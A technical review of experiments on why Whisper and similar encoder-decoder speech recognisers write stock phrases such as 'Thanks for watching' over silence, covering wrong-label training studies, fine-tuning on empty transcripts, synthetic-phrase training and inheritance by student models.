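Researchers could test whether Whisper learned its sign-offs from stray captions by training the same model twice, once with captions on speechless audio and once without. Only OpenAI could do this with Whisper's own data. Other researchers have run smaller experiments, in which they either added wrong labels to another model's training data or fine-tuned Whisper on recordings labelled as empty.

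### Wrong labels added on purpose

Before Whisper existed, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, added wrong labels to the training data of models that translate between German and English. Like Whisper, these models have an encoder and a decoder that writes one token at a time. The researchers trained one model on 160,000 sentence pairs and four more on the same pairs plus 21,000 wrong ones, in which the translation was unrelated to the source sentence. Some of the wrong sets used only 21 source sentences or 21 translations, each repeated 1,000 times.

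In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) applied the same method to speech. They trained a small recogniser on 104,014 LibriSpeech recordings, then trained others on the same recordings plus 10,000 or 20,000 wrongly transcribed ones.

The translation results in the table are for 21 German test sentences. The word error rates are for the recognisers with 10,000 wrong transcripts, averaged over four LibriSpeech test sets.

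| Inputs in the wrong pairs | Wrong texts | Translation | Speech recognition | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no wrong pairs | | no hallucinations | | 11.4% |
| all different | a few, repeated | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of a repeated text | mostly copies of the repeated texts | 27.4% |
| all different | all different | 7 hallucinations, no copies | more hallucinations when noise comes before the speech | 13.9% |
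| a few, repeated | all different | 16 loops | no clear pattern | 12.2% |
| a few, repeated | a few, repeated | wrong pairs memorised | loops | 15.4% |

According to the captions account, many different recordings of music and room tone shared a few captions. When the wrong training pairs likewise matched many different inputs with a few texts, both kinds of model reproduced those texts. The translation model did so even for sentences that were not in its training data. For example, it translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's comment on a victory.

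The German sentences in these wrong pairs came from a different collection from the correct ones, and the test sentences resembled those in the wrong pairs. On ordinary test sentences from the main collection, BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell only from 33.7 to 33.3. The repeated translations therefore seem to have appeared mainly for the kind of input they had been paired with in training. The captions account explains the output on silence in the same way. But 21 sentences is a small test, and when translating from English to German, the model copied a repeated text only twice.

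In the speech experiment, the wrong transcripts were attached to ordinary speech, and the model reproduced them when transcribing such speech. They raised the word error rate by about 9 percentage points on clear recordings and about 23 on harder ones. This suggests that the model is more likely to output a repeated text when the words are hard to recognise. Suppose the model gives one repeated transcript a probability of 8% on every recording. If the speech is clear, the correct transcript gets a much higher probability. If it is unclear, the probability is spread over many possible transcripts, each of which may get less than 8%. Captions attached to the wrong audio could therefore produce stock phrases over unclear speech as well as over silence.

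Mistimed captions more closely resemble the training set in which every wrong text was different. Frieske and Shi found that the recogniser trained on that set hallucinated more when they put random noise before the speech, but not when they spread the noise over the whole recording. The invented sentences were generally not copied from the training text. Mistimed captions might therefore explain some of the texts that Whisper writes only once, while repeated captions explain its stock phrases.

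Loops came from different kinds of wrong training pairs in the two experiments. In translation, they came from repeated source sentences whose translations kept changing, whereas in speech they came from repeated recordings with repeated transcripts. Frieske and Shi nevertheless describe their result as consistent with the earlier one.

Neither team paired silent audio with wrong text. The experiments make it more plausible that stray captions could produce Whisper's stock phrases, but they do not show how many it would take or whether Whisper's training data contained enough.

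### Training on recordings labelled as empty

To reduce Whisper's hallucinations, researchers train it on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Wang and colleagues found that masking attention heads 1, 6 and 11 in the decoder reduced hallucinations, then trained those heads further and left the rest of large-v3 unchanged. They used 105 hours of noise, music and other non-speech sounds, all with empty transcripts. For comparison, they also trained the whole decoder on the same recordings.

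| Version of large-v3 | City-noise clips with text | Word error rate, clean / harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| original | 99.97% | 2.12% / 4.07% |
| three heads, 3 passes over the data | 69.79% | 2.16% / 4.08% |
| three heads, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% / 4.13% |
| whole decoder, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% / 100% |

A recogniser that never writes anything has a word error rate of 100%, because it misses every word. The retrained decoder had probably learned to write nothing. Since every target transcript in its new training data was empty, it could reach the lowest penalty by always stopping immediately, whether or not anyone was speaking.

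Training only three heads per layer limited the damage. The five-pass version also produced 91 hallucinations of more than five tokens, instead of 742. Its accuracy on speech was almost unchanged, but the word error rate began to rise more steeply with further training. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on English audiobook readings. They also chose five passes by looking at the same test recordings, so the balance between hallucinations and accuracy might be less favourable on new ones.

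Developers can also include speechless recordings when they first train a model. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, did this with Canary, a recogniser from the chip company NVIDIA that also has an encoder and a decoder. They used 300 hours of speechless audio, compared with about 81,000 hours of speech, and sampled it more often than its small share would suggest. They then measured how many characters each model wrote per minute of music and noise:

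- Whisper large-v3 wrote 114.8;
- Canary without the speechless recordings wrote 95.6;
- Canary with them wrote 70.8.

Even the best of these models wrote the equivalent of three or four sign-offs a minute, counting "Thanks for watching!" as 20 characters. Some of the music contains singing, so part of the text may have been correct. The recordings reduced Canary's output by 26%, but this can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' reduction, because they counted clips instead of characters.

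Mesolitica also included speechless audio when it adapted Whisper to Malay. Its version of turbo wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips in Zolkepli's test and 9.3% of the clips of other sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of the stock phrases spoken by synthetic voices, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips that repeated a sound unit. Zolkepli concludes that the model had become less likely to write in general, rather than better at recognising silence.

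The low recovery rate is weak evidence that training on empty labels made the model skip real speech, because the phrases are in 83 languages and Mesolitica had specialised the model in Malay. Its character error rate in a typical language was 126%, compared with 8% for turbo. Mesolitica's version of large-v2 recovered fewer phrases (31.3%), although it still wrote words on 76.0% of the clips of other sounds. Much of the loss probably came from the model becoming worse at other languages. The missing repeated speech is better evidence that the training made the model skip real speech.

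### Teaching the phrases as well as the silence

Zolkepli tried to prevent this by training large-v3 on recordings of people saying "Thanks for watching", with those words as the transcript, and on recordings without speech, with an empty transcript. The model can only match both kinds of transcript by using the audio.

As he did for his tests, he had text-to-speech programs say the 3,882 phrases that occurred at least twice on his list, and discarded unclear recordings. This left 22,845 training clips, or 12.5 hours. The full training set was as follows:

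| Clips | Number | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| noise and other sounds | 16,983 | nothing |
| music | 7,170 | nothing |
| real recordings of the kind on which Whisper had failed | 3,656 | nothing |
| room tone | 59 | nothing |
| Malay and other real speech | 5,801 | the transcript |
| a sound unit repeated a known number of times | 2,514 | the same number of repeats |
| synthetic voices saying stock phrases | 22,845 | the phrase |

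Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same settings, but only one received the synthetic clips. Training updated all of large-v3's weights in three pairs. The other 30 used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. The developer chooses the rank of these matrices, which determines how many numbers they contain. Each model trained for 1,000 steps on 16 clips at a time.

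On the 4,421 real clips in which a detector had found no speech, adding the synthetic phrases lowered the share transcribed with invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs. The median change was a drop of 11.8 percentage points. The share of spoken phrases that the model recovered rose in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. English accuracy on LibriSpeech hardly changed.

One of the 31 improvements is misleading, because the model without the synthetic clips had broken down in training. That model recovered none of the phrases and got 98.5% of the words in LibriSpeech wrong. Zolkepli kept this pair in the count and notes that the result would be 30 of 32 without it.

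He also looked separately at the 30 pairs in which both models had an English word error rate of 4.0% or less. The synthetic clips reduced invented words in all 30. The model he calls the best is not in these pairs because its word error rate was 4.1%. The table compares that model with its partner and also shows the model with the fewest invented words among those that met the limit.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Zolkepli's best model | Its partner without synthetic clips | Quietest model within the limit | Its partner without synthetic clips |
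|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speechless clips with words | 99.9% | 47.8% | 15.0% | 61.1% | 97.9% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% | 51.1% | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| English word error rate | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Average character error rate in 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.5% | 53.7% |

The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), compared with 61.9% for large-v3. On the real recordings, which are a more varied test, it still invented words almost half the time. It also belongs to one of the two pairs in which the synthetic clips increased the amount of invented text. Without those clips, the model wrote much less text but recovered barely half of the spoken phrases.

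Every retrained model did worse than the original across the 58 languages. The best model's average character error rate was 9.3 points higher than large-v3's. A few languages might account for much of the gap, because the average includes some that Whisper could already hardly transcribe. Zolkepli also tested only 20 clips per language. He suggests that longer training might reverse the decline, since each model was trained on only a fraction of the data, but he has not tested this.

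### Why the synthetic clips helped

Adding 22,845 clips of synthetic speech also cut the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. Each model was trained on 16,000 clips in total, so roughly 12,300 would have had empty transcripts without the added speech and 7,500 with it.

In most pairs, the model with fewer empty examples wrote less over noise, although it might be expected to write more. Zolkepli's explanation is that the spoken phrases force the model to learn the difference between speech and other sound. He regards the change in balance as part of how the method works, not as a flaw in the comparison.

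But his experiment can't show that the clips had to contain stock phrases to help. The rest of the speech in the training set was largely Malay, whereas the synthetic clips covered 83 languages, so ordinary sentences in those languages might have helped as much. To check this, he would need a third model in each group, trained with the same number of synthetic clips in the same voices, but containing ordinary sentences instead of stock phrases.

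Zolkepli acknowledges that the model might also have learned to recognise the synthetic voices. The synthetic clips are clean, while many of the clips with empty transcripts contain noise. A model could therefore lower its training loss by writing text for clean voices and nothing for noisy audio. Its LibriSpeech score would hardly reveal this, because LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, which people record in quiet rooms.

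The gain in phrase recovery probably comes partly from training on the phrases used in the test. The training and test sets together contain 29,112 synthetic clips of at most 3,882 phrases, an average of more than seven clips per phrase. Zolkepli kept the test clips out of training but doesn't say whether he did the same with the phrases. If he didn't, the model was trained on other clips of most of the test phrases. This objection applies less to the drop in invented words, which he measured on real recordings.

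Training loss, which developers usually watch, was a poor guide to which data worked better. The LoRA models trained without synthetic clips finished with a median loss of 0.32, compared with 0.62 for those trained with them. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so a training set with more of them gives a lower loss even if the model gets worse at transcribing speech.

All these results come from a preprint by one author, who works for the company that made one of the speech generators. He ran each configuration once and chose the best model from 66 by its scores on the test data, so that model may do somewhat worse on new recordings. The consistency across 30 pairs is stronger evidence than the figures for any one model. But all the pairs used the same clips, so they don't show whether another set of synthetic phrases would work as well. He has released the test recordings, the phrase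 list and the synthetic clips, which should make the results easier to check.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

Zolkepli also varied which parts of the network he trained. He trained only the attention heads in half of the LoRA pairs and added the feed-forward layers in the rest.

When the training set included the synthetic clips, training the feed-forward parts as well as the attention heads reduced invented words in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. The number of trained parameters does not explain this. A model with 14.4 million trained parameters across the attention heads and feed-forward parts wrote words on 69.5% of the real speechless clips, while one with 62.9 million in the attention heads alone did so on 89.6%. Without the synthetic clips, training the feed-forward parts helped in only 7 of 15 comparisons.

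Zolkepli concludes from this that "learning to stop lives in the feed-forward layers". The claim is too strong, since Wang and colleagues cut the rate on city noise to 15.51% by training only attention heads. The two results are compatible if attention heads can learn to stop when all the training examples are empty, but less easily when the model also has to learn new speech. The difference could also come from the clips or the training settings.

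The result also does not show where the model stores the original behaviour. The parameter counts that Zolkepli reports match matrices in every layer of both the encoder and the decoder. The feed-forward parts could have helped by making the encoder better at separating speech from noise, the decoder more likely to stop, or both.

### What a repair shows about the cause

Training Whisper on silent audio with empty transcripts should reduce sign-offs whether the model learned them from stray captions, linked them to padding or defaulted to them as common phrases. Such training has removed many of the sign-offs, but this doesn't show how Whisper learned to produce them.

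Wang and colleagues left the encoder unchanged during training. Afterwards, the decoder stopped producing text for most noise clips but still transcribed speech. The encoder's original features must therefore have contained enough information to tell most of those clips from speech.

Canary provides better evidence about the role of the captions. Puvvada and colleagues trained it on public and in-house speech collections rather than a huge set of internet captions like Whisper's. When trained without examples that lacked speech, it still wrote 83% as many characters over music and noise as large-v3 did. An encoder-decoder model can apparently learn to write text over noise without training on Whisper's captions. This fits the Swedish team's suggestion that Whisper's training data had too few examples with neither speech nor a transcript.

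But a character count doesn't show which words Canary wrote. If they were short words such as "so", the result would help explain why a model writes something, but not why Whisper writes subtitle credits. The in-house recordings, which made up more than half of Canary's training speech, may also have had mismatched transcripts.

A better test would change only the suspected cause. Researchers could train two models from scratch on an open collection of internet audio, such as the one behind OLMoASR, but remove the speechless segments that have captions from one model's training data. Relabelling those segments as empty would also give the model extra training in writing nothing, so removing them would better isolate the effect of the bad captions. If only the model trained with the captions wrote subtitle credits over silence, the captions would be the cause in that model, and very probably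 in Whisper too.

### Whether other models inherit the habit

Developers also use transcripts written by Whisper to train other models, so those models might learn to write sign-offs too.

Raunak and colleagues measured the first half of this process with their translation models. They had each model translate the original 160,000 German sentences again, as a developer might do to prepare data for a student. They then used a detector to find translations that matched their source poorly and either looped or appeared for more than one source sentence. It flagged 41 in the original data, 120 in the output of the model trained without wrong pairs, and 688 in the output of the model trained on repeated wrong translations. A teacher can therefore multiply the repeated errors in its training data. The researchers did not filter the new translations or train students on them.

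Developers who use Whisper's transcripts to train other models filter the transcripts first. One such model is Distil-Whisper, a smaller recogniser. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) acknowledges that Whisper's transcripts contain hallucinations. The filter compares each Whisper transcript with the one that came with the recording, and discards the example if the word error rate between them is above a threshold.

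Such a filter would catch a sign-off in a short clip but could miss one at the end of a long passage. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If someone says 75 words and Whisper adds "Thanks for watching", the three extra words give an error rate of 4%, so the example stays in the training data.

To build Granary, a collection of speech in 25 European languages, NVIDIA used a voice activity detector to send mainly speech to Whisper large-v3 (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025). It then removed transcripts with repeated strings of words, unusually long words or common hallucinated phrases, such as "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitle credit to Canada's French-language public broadcaster. It also dropped recordings in the wrong language and those with an implausible number of characters for their length. The filters left 643,000 of about 1.06 million hours.

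Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes examples of the error without teaching the student to avoid it. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes that example, so the student never sees the mistake or its correction. Speech collections also contain few silent clips, so the student gets almost no practice at returning an empty transcript. He says the student "inherits the teacher's prior everywhere else".

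A student model's lack of training on silent audio is a good reason to expect it to write something over silence, but a weaker reason to expect Whisper's sign-offs and credits. A student trained from scratch could learn those phrases from the filtered transcripts only if the filters missed them or people really said them in the recordings.

A student model that starts with its teacher's weights can keep phrases that are absent from its new training data. Turbo, which OpenAI cut down from large-v3, may be an example, but OpenAI has not said whether it removed hallucinations from the data for turbo's extra training.

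A student can also hallucinate less than its teacher, as large-v3 does compared with large-v2. Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper or NVIDIA's models, but Wang and colleagues report that *Distil-Whisper* found the student hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings. This is the opposite of what would happen if the student simply copied its teacher's errors, but long recordings are mostly speech, so the finding may not apply to silence.

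Zolkepli's argument applies less strongly to NVIDIA's later models because of their training data. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) describe adding 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, partly because of hallucinations "potentially inherited" from Whisper. They took this audio from material that the Granary filters had set aside, so the models may have been trained on some of the recordings on which Whisper had failed, now with correct transcripts.

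The researchers also assigned languages to these recordings at random, so that Canary-1B-v2 would learn to write nothing whichever language the user had set. Whisper got little practice at this under the format OpenAI published. Zolkepli acknowledges the added silence, but argues that it teaches a model to suppress real speech too unless the training data also include recordings of people saying the stock phrases. Unlike his training set, NVIDIA's is mostly speech, and only about 2% of its 1.7 million hours is speechless audio. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model that lost its ability to transcribe had trained only on empty examples.

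Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 also has the advantage of using a transducer, a type of decoder that, like CTC, can output a blank when there is nothing to write. It might therefore behave differently from Canary-1B-v2 on silence, even if both were trained on the same transcripts.

The figures of 95.6 and 70.8 characters a minute are for the first Canary, which NVIDIA released before Granary existed, so they can't show inheritance from Granary's transcripts. Because the first Canary already wrote nearly as much text over noise as Whisper, a high rate in a later model would not be enough to prove that it inherited the behaviour from those transcripts.

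The wording of what a student model writes on silence would be better evidence of whether its errors come from Whisper. Researchers could train two student models on the same recordings, one with Whisper's filtered transcripts and the other with transcripts written by people, and then run both on silence. If only the model trained on Whisper's transcripts wrote credits such as "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", the credits must have come from Whisper.
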